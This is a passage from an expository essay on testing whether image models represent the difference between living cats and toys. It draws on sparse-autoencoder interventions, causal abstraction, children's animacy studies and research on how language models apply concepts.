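Each entry $f_k$ is a *feature*, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $\mathbf{d}_k$, is its direction in the original space. Training minimises

$$\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_k f_k$$

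The first term penalises a poor copy. The second penalises activity, so that most features stay at zero for any one patch. Researchers hope that the lowest total penalty will come from rebuilding a patch of cat with a few features, such as "tabby stripes" and "ear", that each have their own meaning.

Some of the resulting features correspond to recognisable categories. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) studied DINOv2, an image network trained without labels or captions. They checked whether the classes that activate a feature make up a complete category in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words from the specific to the general. Across all layers, 479 of 491,520 features covered a category almost completely, compared with 6 for random directions and none for DINOv2's own activation values. A feature that responds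 to a single class also counts as complete, so the total may overstate how well the method works. But in one late layer, 90 features that each responded to several classes matched a whole category, such as whales, warships, or the group containing sharks and rays.

Whales look alike, so a feature that activates for whales may still track appearance. WordNet also has a category for living things, which range from orchids to spiders. A feature that activated across that category but not for teddy bears would be much harder to explain by shared appearance.

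### Are the features understandable?

Pach and colleagues score a feature by the similarity of the pictures that activate it. If $a_n$ is the strength of the feature's response to picture $n$, scaled from 0 to 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the similarity of pictures $n$ and $m$ according to a separate image network, the score is

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m}$$

In the CLIP layers examined, the best of the original numbers scored 0.01, while the best autoencoder features scored between 0.57 and 1.00. When people were asked which of two sets of pictures had the clearer common theme, their answers matched the score 82.8% of the time.

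This measure suits features such as "koala". A feature that truly represented being alive would probably score badly, because a cat, a trout and an oak tree look very different. Choosing features by this score would therefore tend to discard the ones that would support the semantic interpretation.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a more general problem. They trained 27 combinations of autoencoder, image network and picture collection, and all of them rebuilt the network's activity well, accounting for 89% to 99% of its variation. A language model then used captions of the pictures that most activated each feature to guess what the feature responds to, and used that guess to predict the feature's response to other pictures. The average correlation between predicted and actual responses ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The other standard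 measures of clarity hardly correlated with this one and, for the most part, hardly correlated with each other.

Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may partly reflect errors in the captions. They also instructed their captioning program to describe texture, shapes and colours, so it would have had trouble labelling a feature "alive" even if that feature tracked life perfectly.

Features can also disappear when someone repeats the procedure. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, retrained autoencoders on the same embeddings with different random starting points. The average match between the two sets of directions was only 0.16, where 1 is perfect, but it was 0.92 for the 512 most active of the 4,096 features. A "living cat" feature is probably among the rarely used ones, so a second autoencoder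 might not contain it. Researchers should therefore train several autoencoders and keep only the features that recur.

### What happens when researchers change a feature

A feature's direction makes interventions possible, which neither a probe nor a gallery of pictures can replace. The table describes four of them.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Stevens and colleagues | Lowered a "blue feathers" feature in CLIP for a picture of a blue jay | The label became Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue |
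| Stevens and colleagues | Lowered a "sand" feature in DINOv2 across a whole picture | Sandy areas became "earth, ground" or "water", and other areas hardly changed |
| Joseph and colleagues | Set features for writing to zero in CLIP | Accuracy on photographs with misleading words rose from 54% to 79% on one test set and by 4 to 6 points on two others |
| Joseph and colleagues | Set features for land and water backgrounds to zero in CLIP | Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 22.4% to 24.6% |

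The last two results come from *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025). The result for writing applies directly to toys, which often have printed tags. It required removing 495 of 49,152 features, which lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by only 0.7 percentage points.

The result for backgrounds is weak, even though accuracy improved. The task was to classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds, so guessing would give 50%, but CLIP was right only 22.4% of the time. When Joseph and colleagues allowed small losses on other combinations, accuracy rose to 36.6%, still worse than guessing. Either they missed many of the features that represent the background, or CLIP has little other information it can use to classify these birds.

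Most features also have little clear effect. In the deeper layers of CLIP, only about 10% to 15% of them moved the output towards a narrow set of words when researchers amplified them. Stevens and colleagues report selected examples and give no overall success rate. Their examples do show that a single feature can affect a label in the way its name predicts, but features for blue feathers and sand are what we would expect to find if the model were matching patterns.

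### A test for a "living" feature

No published experiment appears to have changed a model's feature for being alive and checked how that affects the way it treats cats and toys. Existing methods are enough to design one.

The researcher first photographs living and plush cats in the same rooms and similar poses, and looks for features that are more active for the living ones. Joseph and colleagues selected their background features by a rule of this kind, which here becomes

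$$\bar f_k(\text{living}) - \bar f_k(\text{toy}) > \tau$$

where the bars denote averages and $\tau$ is a threshold. The list will include fur, wet eyes and much else. Cue-conflict cases shorten it. A feature for life should stay on for a hairless cat and for a cat in a jumper, and stay off for a fur rug.

The next step is to change one surviving feature from its present value $f_k$ to a new value $c$. Stevens and colleagues rebuild the activity from the changed features and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to copy. Everything except the change then cancels out:

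$$\mathbf{x}' = (\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}) + \hat{\mathbf{x}}' = \mathbf{x} + (c-f_k)\,\mathbf{d}_k$$

So the intervention pushes along a single direction. Adding back the part the autoencoder failed to copy is important, since otherwise the answers about fur might change only because the autoencoder copied the fur badly.

A long enough push can change the classifier's answer whatever the direction represents, so the size of the push needs care. If the classifier is the simple one that computes $s = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e}+b$, a push of length $L$ along a unit direction $\mathbf{d}$ changes the score by $L\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}$. A random direction in 512 dimensions typically overlaps with $\mathbf{w}$ by about $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 4%, so a random push will often change the answer if it is roughly 23 times as long as the shortest push that can. The safest value for $c$ is one the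 feature takes naturally, such as its value for a living cat in the same pose. The researcher should also try pushes of equal length in random directions.

Pach and colleagues changed single features in the CLIP encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. This let them insert a concept into its answers or suppress one without altering its language model. As a last step, a researcher could use the same method to strengthen the candidate feature while LLaVA processes a picture of a plush cat, then ask it the questions below.

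| Question | If the feature stands for life | If it stands for fur texture | If it only triggers the words "living cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a living cat or a toy? | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Could it walk out of the room? | Changes | Probably changes | Stays |
| Does the surface look shaggy or smooth? | Stays | Changes | Stays |
| What colour is it? | Stays | Stays | Stays |

A feature for fur probably changes the answer about walking, because a model that detects more fur may infer that the animal is alive. The question about the surface is therefore essential, and it has to be about how the surface looks rather than what it is made of, because a model that classified the object as a living cat could reasonably infer that the shaggy material is fur and not polyester.

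The answers should also change on the same pictures. Suppose the label changes for 80% of the plush cats and the answer about walking changes for 75%. If the two changes were unrelated, both would occur for about 60% of the pictures ($0.80\times0.75$). If they depend on one state, the figure could be as high as 75%. Some of the excess over 60% could come from pictures that are borderline for every question, so the researcher should compare clear-cut toys separately.

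The reverse intervention, lowering the feature for a living cat, is also worth running. If raising the feature makes the model classify a toy as living, but lowering it doesn't make the model classify a living cat as a toy, the feature is at most one of several contributors to the classification.

### Features with misleading names

Researchers usually name a feature after the pictures that activate it most, but those pictures can have several things in common. For example, Stevens and colleagues found a feature in CLIP that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. When they looked for a counterpart in DINOv2, they found a feature that responded to their Brazilian pictures, but across a large collection of images it responded most strongly to lamps.

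A "living cat" feature could turn out the same way. If its top hundred pictures all show living cats, they probably also all show whiskers, and many will be snapshots taken indoors. More pictures of the same kind won't show which of these the feature responds to.

Researchers can test a feature's name by choosing pictures to which the feature should respond differently under rival names. CLIP's Brazil feature passed a small test of this kind, but DINOv2's failed. A picture of a glass-eyed toy with whiskers would test the cat feature in the same way. Like cue-conflict tests of a model's answers, these tests rule out only the rival cues that somebody thinks of.

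Stevens and colleagues found a feature in CLIP that responded to accidents in both photographs and cartoons. It was more abstract than any accident feature they found in DINOv2. But such abstraction can make it harder to tell cats from toys, because a "cat" feature that ignores style would respond equally to a living cat and a cartoon of one.

### Mappings that can match anything

Interventions are most convincing when a whole pattern of results fits a simple hypothesis about how the model works. *Causal abstraction* makes this precise. The researcher writes a small algorithm, for instance one that uses the visible evidence to set a variable called "alive" and then uses that variable to answer every question. The researcher then maps the variable to some part of the network's activity, and copies that activity from the network's run on one picture into its run on another. If the network's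 answers change just as the algorithm's would when its variable is swapped in the same way, the network counts as implementing the algorithm.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any network meets this standard for any algorithm. The proof needs only fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different activity. A sufficiently flexible mapping can then in effect identify the input from the activity, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and rearrange the activity to produce that result, so the mapping contains the algorithm even if the network doesn't.

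Their experiments show that this happens in practice. One task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". With flexible mappings, language models whose parameters were still random matched an algorithm for the task on 100% of the interventions, as did small trained models that can't do the task. By this standard, an untrained network could count as representing living cats.

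The problem doesn't arise if the mapping has to be linear. A push along one feature's direction is linear, so the proof doesn't apply to the test for a "living" feature. But Sutter and colleagues also cite evidence that networks encode some properties in non-linear ways, which a researcher who allows only linear mappings may miss. If non-linear mappings are allowed, there is no principled way to decide how complex they can be. Sutter and colleagues also found that the mapping could become simpler as training progressed, so it may be useful to report how complex a mapping had to be along with how well it worked.

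Searching through many features can mislead in the same way, though less severely. Suppose each of 24,576 features switched on or off at random for each of 15 pictures. The expected number that separate the cats from the toys perfectly is $24{,}576/2^{15} = 0.75$, and the chance of finding at least one is about 53%. Real features don't switch at random, but the remedy is the same. The researcher should choose the feature on one set of pictures, test it on another, and run the whole search on an untrained network as well.

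### One concept in several pieces

The two networks that drew the same skull were organised very differently inside. Kumar and colleagues suggest that conventional training tends to produce what they call a *fractured entangled representation*. A representation is fractured when the network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, each used in different contexts, and entangled when pieces that should be independent affect one another. For example, changing the hair colour in a generated picture may also change the leaves in the background. They compare such a representation to badly written software in which someone has copied the same routine into many files.

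A cat classifier organised like this might have one piece that detects life from faces, another from posture and a third from outdoor scenes. All three could be reliable. But increasing the first one's activation would change the answer only for pictures with a visible face, and if that piece also encoded fur, the model's answers about the surface would change too. The intervention test would fail even though the model as a whole separated cats from toys very well.

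A supporter of the semantic interpretation could reply that the three pieces together make up the state, so the researcher should change them all at once. That may be right, but a researcher who can combine any number of features is again using a more flexible mapping. Separate pieces also fail the third working criterion unless something later in the network joins them into one state. A researcher could look for this by checking whether all three pieces affect a common feature in a later layer.

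Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that this idea extends to large models. They also expect fracture to do most harm where training examples are sparse, because the network may fail to apply a principle there that it has learned elsewhere. This can be tested on the cat classifier. A fractured model should do well on ordinary cats and ordinary postures but fail on rare combinations, such as a hairless cat seen from behind.

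### Which findings would favour which interpretation?

Interventions can also test whether each cue affects the answer independently. In the five-cue vote, each cue adds a fixed amount to the score, so removing the seam feature should change the score by the same amount for a cat in a knitted jumper as for a toy with seams on its belly. If a model instead combines the cues into a judgement about the body, the change should be much smaller for the cat. Equal changes would be good evidence for a simple version of the pattern-matching interpretation, but unequal changes would be weaker evidence for the semantic one, since a model might have learned "seam on a garment" as another cue.

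| Finding | What it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| One feature responds to the eyes alone and to posture alone, and changing it changes the label and related answers but not answers about the surface | Semantic | No single surface cue predicts the whole pattern |
| Correcting that feature also corrects the answer when a toy has fooled the model | Semantic | The state was wrong about the toy and caused the error |
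| The candidate feature switches on for a fur rug | Pattern-matching | It follows texture without an animal |
| Removing the features for fabric, seams and background reduces accuracy to guessing, even for pictures with clear eyes and posture | Pattern-matching | The answers depended on those cues |
| A probe reads "alive" with 97% accuracy | Neither | The model may not use the information, and the probe may read a cue |
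| A feature's top pictures all show living cats | Neither | They share many cues |
| A highly flexible mapping matches the network to an algorithm with a variable for life | Neither | Untrained networks can pass |
| A search finds no feature for life | Neither | The autoencoder may have missed it, or the network may encode life in several pieces or non-linearly |

Setting many features to zero can leave activity unlike anything the network produces for real pictures, and the network might then fail at everything. Before attributing a failure to the loss of the cues, the researcher should remove an equal number of other, equally active features and check that the network still recognises cats.

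## Does the model connect the distinction to other knowledge?

A living cat needs food, has organs, grows older and can die. None of this is true of a plush cat, though its owner can open a seam and restuff it. Someone who sorted photographs of cats and toys perfectly without knowing any of this would have learned a sorting rule, but most of us would hesitate to say that they knew what a living cat was.

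According to *What Preschoolers Know About Animate and Inanimate Objects*, adults expect a cat, but not a chair, to respond to other animals, have internal organs that keep it alive, have psychological states and, above all, be able to move by itself. Inferential theories of meaning treat such connections as part of what "cat" means, but the connections are useful evidence under other theories too. Psychologists have long used them to study children too young to define "alive".

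### What children infer about toys

*Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults* (Carey, 1988) records a conversation about a stuffed bear between Carey and her daughter Eliza, then about three and a half. Eliza said the bear had no bones or blood inside because "she's not a big, real person". She also said the bear could never die and would always be alive. When asked directly, she said the bear was dead, and finally that it was in between alive and dead and sometimes moved.

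Eliza was right about the bear's insides, but she didn't use "alive" and "dead" as adults do. Carey argues that preschool children have a single notion that combines being dead with being inanimate, unreal or absent. When she asked them for examples of things that are not alive, they named George Washington, their grandfathers and monsters, but not tables or chairs. Between the ages of 4 and 10, children learn that organs work together to supply the body with food and air, and they come to put animals and plants into one category of living things.

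A wrong answer to "is it alive?" may therefore show only that a child uses the word "alive" differently. Researchers avoid this problem by asking about the consequences of being alive. In a *projection* task, they tell a child that one animal has some biological property and ask which other things have it.

Carey's 1985 experiments used an actual mechanical monkey but pictures of the animals. According to Tarlowski's *Ontological Constraints in Children's Inductive Inferences* (2018), children seldom extended biological properties to the monkey when the task involved unfamiliar animals. When it did not, they extended these properties to the monkey as often as to familiar animals.

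Children did better with statues. *First Principles Organize Attention to and Learning About Relevant Data* (Gelman, 1990) describes a 1988 experiment in which Massey and Gelman showed 3- and 4-year-olds 20 colour photographs and asked whether each thing could go up and down a hill by itself. The photographs showed mammals, other animals, animal-like statues, wheeled objects and complex rigid objects, with four of each. None of a separate group of children could name the things in the pictures, and neither could most of the undergraduates asked, so the children in the experiment probably weren't repeating something they had heard about, for example, echidnas.

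The statues looked more like the mammals than the other animals did, but the children reliably answered that both kinds of animal could manage the hill and that the statues could not. Twelve of the 20 children followed the rule that all the animals, and none of the objects, could move themselves. Another five followed it except when they thought a particular animal was too small or the hill too big.

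One child said that a metal figurine couldn't go down the hill because it had no feet, and still denied that it had feet when the experimenter pointed to them. The same child said that an echidna could go down because it had feet, then admitted to not being able to see them. The child seems to have decided what kind of thing each picture showed and worked out its parts from that. A rule that only added up visible cues would have counted the figurine's feet as evidence that it could go down the hill.

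The children also used surface cues. They described the statues as shiny, glued or not furry, and mentioned the animals' hair and skin. Gelman thinks that an early concern with what makes things move leads children to notice these cues. But the children might have learned to recognise animal surfaces first, and later that things with such surfaces can move.

Further studies by Massey showed that the grouping depends on the question. Adults asked to match the pictures by similarity put the statues with the mammals. When 3- and 4-year-olds saw three pictures at a time, they made different choices when asked which things looked most alike than when asked which ones could go up a hill. A single measure of similarity could not produce both sets of choices.

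Gelman and a colleague also interviewed ten children each at ages 3, 4 and 5 without showing them any pictures. The 5-year-olds said that people, elephants, cats, mice and birds all have blood and bones inside. For dolls and puppets, they mentioned the material, batteries or strings, or said there was nothing inside. The 4-year-olds gave similar answers but mentioned food more and organs less, and hardly any mentioned mechanisms.

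Frank Keil's *transformation* stories, published in 1989, test which changes children think an animal can undergo and still be the same kind of animal. JoVE's *Categories and Inductive Inferences* describes one in which someone alters a raccoon step by step until it resembles a skunk in every way. The child then says which animal it is. JoVE's version of the scoring gives 1 point for "skunk", 2 for an uncertain answer and 3 for "raccoon".

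Younger children usually accept that the raccoon has become a skunk, and older children usually don't. But according to Tarlowski, Keil found that even 5-year-olds denied that anyone could turn a toy bird into a real one. For these children, the boundary between animals and toys was firmer than that between two species. *To Be or Not to Be* (2026) used the same method with 189 children and adults and found that they judged transformed foods, which can be both natural and manufactured, differently from other transformed things.

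### Fake, or not alive?

Results for stuffed animals have been less consistent than for statues. Jennifer Jipson and Susan Gelman taught children one new property of a living dog or cat and another of a radio or computer, then asked which property a stuffed animal would have. Four-year-olds consistently chose the living animal's property, and 5-year-olds were undecided. Tarlowski objects that the children had no good option, since a stuffed animal is no more likely to share properties with a radio than with a dog.

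In his own experiments, children learned that an animal had some feature inside it, then chose whether a dissimilar animal or a similar-looking toy replica had it too. They tended to choose the animal. In an earlier study of his, only the children of biology experts made this distinction. Other children extended an internal feature from a horse to a rocking horse as often as to another horse.

A child could also reject a toy for the wrong reason. Children aged 3 to 5 can tell real things from toys by *authenticity*, meaning whether something is what it looks like or an imitation. A child might think that a toy horse lacks a real horse's insides because it is a fake horse, without knowing that only animals have such insides.

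Tarlowski used vehicles to test whether children were only avoiding fakes. A toy truck is fake, but neither it nor a real truck is alive. If only authenticity mattered, children should have preferred a dissimilar real vehicle to a similar toy one, just as they preferred the real animal. They didn't do so consistently, so authenticity alone doesn't explain the results with animals.

Psychologists still disagree about how children make such choices. On one view, children below about 6 rely on perceptual similarity. A later version says that they also use facts they have learned about the things, but only as part of judging overall similarity. Its supporters call a choice *category-consistent* if it agrees with the category, and *category-based* only if the child used the category to reach it. The two interpretations of the cat classifier differ in much the same way.

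### What can infants' behaviour show?

In *Drinking and driving*, Mandler and McDonough (1996) looked for concepts in 14-month-olds by having them imitate simple actions. An experimenter made a toy dog drink from a cup, then gave the infant the cup, another toy animal and a toy vehicle. The infants almost always used the animal. They imitated drinking and sleeping with other animals, and using a key and giving rides with other vehicles. Within each group, the new toy's similarity to the original made no difference.

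Mandler also points out that infants group toy bears with toy seagulls and separate toy seagulls from toy aeroplanes, although a seagull looks more like an aeroplane than a bear (Shutts and Spelke, 2004, *Straddling the Perception-Concept Boundary*). Infants often fail to separate toy dogs from toy cats. Mandler concludes that they have broad concepts of animals and vehicles before narrower ones.

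Paul Quinn and David Rakison are among those who attribute such results to perceptual features. In 1993, Quinn, Eimas and Rosenkrantz showed infants several pictures from one category, such as cats, and then a new cat next to a dog. If the infants looked longer at the dog, this counted as evidence that they had a category for cats that excluded dogs.

In this test, infants of 3 to 4 months treat a dog as new after seeing cats, but don't treat a cat as new after seeing dogs. In *The Role of Bottom-Up Processing in Perceptual Categorization*, French and colleagues explain this asymmetry by the distribution of features in the pictures. The cats' features fall largely within the range of the dogs', so a cat can pass as a dog, but many dogs can't pass as cats. The asymmetry is strong evidence for a perceptual explanation, because knowledge of what cats and dogs are would not predict it.

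Rakison and George Butterworth argued that older infants sort toys by their parts, especially legs and wheels. Gelman describes an experiment that limits this explanation. The researcher cut up toy mammals and vehicles, removed the pieces with eyes, faces or wheels, and joined random pieces from the same category. Twelve-month-olds still distinguished the mammals from the vehicles. They can't have relied on wheels or faces, but they could have used legs or the shape of the remaining surfaces.

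Sorting experiments can't settle the dispute. *Origins of Knowledge* points out that anyone who sorts visible objects has to use some perceived property, whether or not a concept guides the sorting.

Mandler's experiments are also a poor guide to the difference between living cats and toys, because she used only toy animals. Giving a toy dog a pretend drink doesn't show whether an infant thinks the toy needs water. *Infants' understanding of model objects and modeled actions should not be assumed* urges researchers to think critically about what toy models mean to infants.

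Behaviour may be a better guide for infants than appearance. Carey (2000), in *The Origin of Concepts*, cites experiments in which 12-month-olds attributed goals to dots that appeared to chase one another, and followed the attention of a shapeless, faceless robot if it responded to them. In another experiment, 8-month-olds detected something wrong when a furry object that moved by itself turned out to be hollow, but not when the object was only furry or only self-moving. These infants connected how a thing moves with what is inside it. Still pictures don't show movement, so a model trained on them and their captions would have to learn this connection from the text.

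### Adjectives that cancel the noun

English often marks the difference between a cat and a toy with an adjective. Write $N$ for the set of cats and $AN$ for the things that an adjective and "cat" describe together. A *subsective* adjective leaves them cats, while a *privative* adjective takes them out of the category:

$$\text{subsective: } AN\subseteq N \qquad\qquad \text{privative: } AN\cap N=\varnothing$$

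"Hungry" is subsective, since every hungry cat is a cat. Linguists have traditionally classed "fake" as privative, meaning that a fake cat is not a cat, and "toy" and "stuffed" can work the same way. But their effect depends on the noun, since a toy poodle is a living dog and a stuffed pepper is still a pepper. A "stuffed cat" may be a plush toy or a mounted animal that was once a kitten.

Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, asked language models questions of the form "is a fake watch still a watch?" (it usually is) and compared the answers with people's ratings on a five-point scale. The ratings covered 798 adjective-noun pairs, made from 12 adjectives and 102 nouns. Of these pairs, 180 never occurred in C4, a large collection of web text that the researchers used as a substitute for the models' undisclosed training data.

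Almost all the models, including small ones, did as well on the new pairs as on the familiar ones, so they can't have relied only on memorized phrases. But they didn't reproduce the full spread of human ratings.

A model could still get a new adjective-noun pair right by copying the answer from a similar one. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) found that analogy works for many of the pairs but not all. It can fail for "homemade cat" because homemade things are usually still the thing the noun names, but a homemade cat presumably isn't a cat.

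Both studies test only whether the thing described still belongs to the category. A model also needs to identify which other properties still apply once the adjective is added. For example, a plush cat has ears and can fall off a shelf, but it can't hear.

### Correct definitions, wrong applications

A model may be able to define a concept and still misapply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that we can trust exams with only a few of the possible questions because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way.

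They define an *interpretation* of a concept as a function $f$ that marks each possible definition or example as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions $S$ for which

$$f\in\mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

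A person who answers every question in the keystone set $S$ correctly must understand the concept. A model can answer them all correctly and still be wrong elsewhere if its interpretation is outside $\mathcal{F}_h$, the set of ways people interpret the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, and they count a correct definition as a keystone.

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The *potemkin rate* measures their errors on concepts they had defined correctly. Guessing on the classification task is right half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make a score of 1 equivalent to guessing.

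| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Produce an example that meets given conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

Requiring some correct classifications as well as the definition made success on further examples only modestly more likely.

The researchers then asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and, in a separate query, to classify what they had produced. A model with a consistent idea of the concept, even a wrong one, would not contradict itself. The models did so about 11% of the time on average, ranging from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o.

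A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't use. It also points out that no people took the tests, so there is no human error rate to compare with the models'. This gap is serious because the argument depends on people not making such mistakes. The reply also objects to the doubling, but it halves all three rates when the researchers had doubled only the first, so it puts the errors in producing and editing examples at about 20% instead of 40%.

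Some evidence suggests that people's errors are less tidy than the argument requires. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people and 46 open-weight models short problems about everyday causes, such as what happens to soup after someone turns on a stove. Changing one word could reverse the correct answer, and people and models often failed to adjust their answers on the same problems. The task differed from applying a definition, so this result weakens the claim about people but doesn't refute it.

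The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested are now old, but *PotARCin* (2026) found similar contradictions in a related test of five models. The models had to infer a rule for transforming grids from a few examples, write it as a program, and use it in other tasks. When the program was right but another answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1% of the time on one set of puzzles and 17.1% on another. A correct program seldom produces a wrong answer, so low agreement was almost inevitable. The figures show that most of these mistakes didn't come from consistently applying the written rule, but they don't measure how common the mistakes were.

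Learning a definition well can even cause a model to make mistakes. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports 78 cases in which two reasoning models accepted a falsified definition that at least one simpler model rejected. In one case, GPT-5.2 restored the missing phrase in its reasoning and then judged the incomplete definition correct.

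A vision-language model could fail in a similar way with a plush cat. It might explain that living things need food and that plush toys aren't alive, yet say that the plush cat in a picture needs feeding.

### Linking the answers to the picture

None of these tests works on a classifier with only two outputs. A programmer could attach a list of consequences to each output, so that "living cat" also printed "eats, grows, can die". But Model A, the fabric detector, would then be right 97% of the time about whether something eats, without having learned anything new.

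A language model has the opposite problem, because it can learn from text alone that cats eat and plush cats don't. It can therefore answer questions about a stuffed cat without a picture. When asked about "the thing in this picture", it may use the picture only to choose a label and take the rest of its answer from text. People also learn most of what they know about cats' organs from others, so relying on text isn't a fault in itself. But the model could choose the label based on fabric and seams, and correct answers about food would not reveal this.

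In a joint test, the answers must depend on a picture whose subject the model can't simply name and look up. No published study appears to have done this for living animals and toys, but Massey and Gelman's photographs suggest a design. An experimenter could photograph little-known animals, mounted specimens of such animals, and newly sewn plush toys that copy no real species, all in the same rooms. The experimenter would first ask the model to name each one and discard any it recognised.

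The questions should avoid words such as "alive", "animal" and "toy":

| Question about the thing in the picture | Living animal | Mounted animal | Plush creature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it lose weight if nobody fed it for several days? | Yes | No | No |
| Would a small cut in its side close by itself? | Yes | No | No |
| Did it grow to its present size? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Could someone replace its filling? | No | Yes | Yes |
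| Is its back darker than its belly? | Depends on the picture | Depends on the picture | Depends on the picture |

The mounted animal makes the test harder because the correct answers for it match the living animal's on one question and the plush toy's on the others. A model that only sorted things into "living" and "not living" would get at least one of these answers wrong, unless it used other information from the picture. The colour question checks whether the model can use the picture when the answer doesn't depend on what kind of thing is shown.

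Each question needs its own conversation so the model can't copy its earlier answers. The experimenter should also repeat the questions without the picture and with a picture of something else. If the answers stay the same, they came from the text.

Suppose a trial consists of asking the first four questions about one living animal and one plush creature, and counts as a success only if all eight answers are right. Independent guesses would succeed once in 256 trials. But a model that guessed "living" or "plush" for each picture and then answered consistently would succeed in a quarter of them, so 25% is the more useful baseline. A model that ignored the pictures would give the same answers for both and never succeed.

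The model's errors can also show whether it connects the distinction to other knowledge. Suppose it mistakes 10 of 100 stuffed toys for living animals. If its other answers depend on the same internal state, it should also say that nearly all of those 10 would lose weight without food. If it answers the food question separately, with an unrelated 10% error rate, it should say this about only one or so of them.

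To find out whether the picture contributes more than a label, the experimenter could ask the model for a short label, then repeat the questions with only that label. Equal accuracy would mean the label was enough. Some questions should therefore depend on details that a label leaves out. For example, a stuffed toy with a split seam will spill its filling when shaken, and an animal with a splint on one leg will probably walk better in a few weeks.

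The test should also include parts that the picture hides. The child in Massey and Gelman's experiment sensibly used knowledge about animals to infer that the echidna had feet. A model that says a five-legged dog has four legs is using the same kind of knowledge, but its answer contradicts the picture. A model that properly connects its knowledge with what the picture shows should infer that an unfamiliar animal standing in long grass has feet, and still count three legs on a dog that has visibly lost one.
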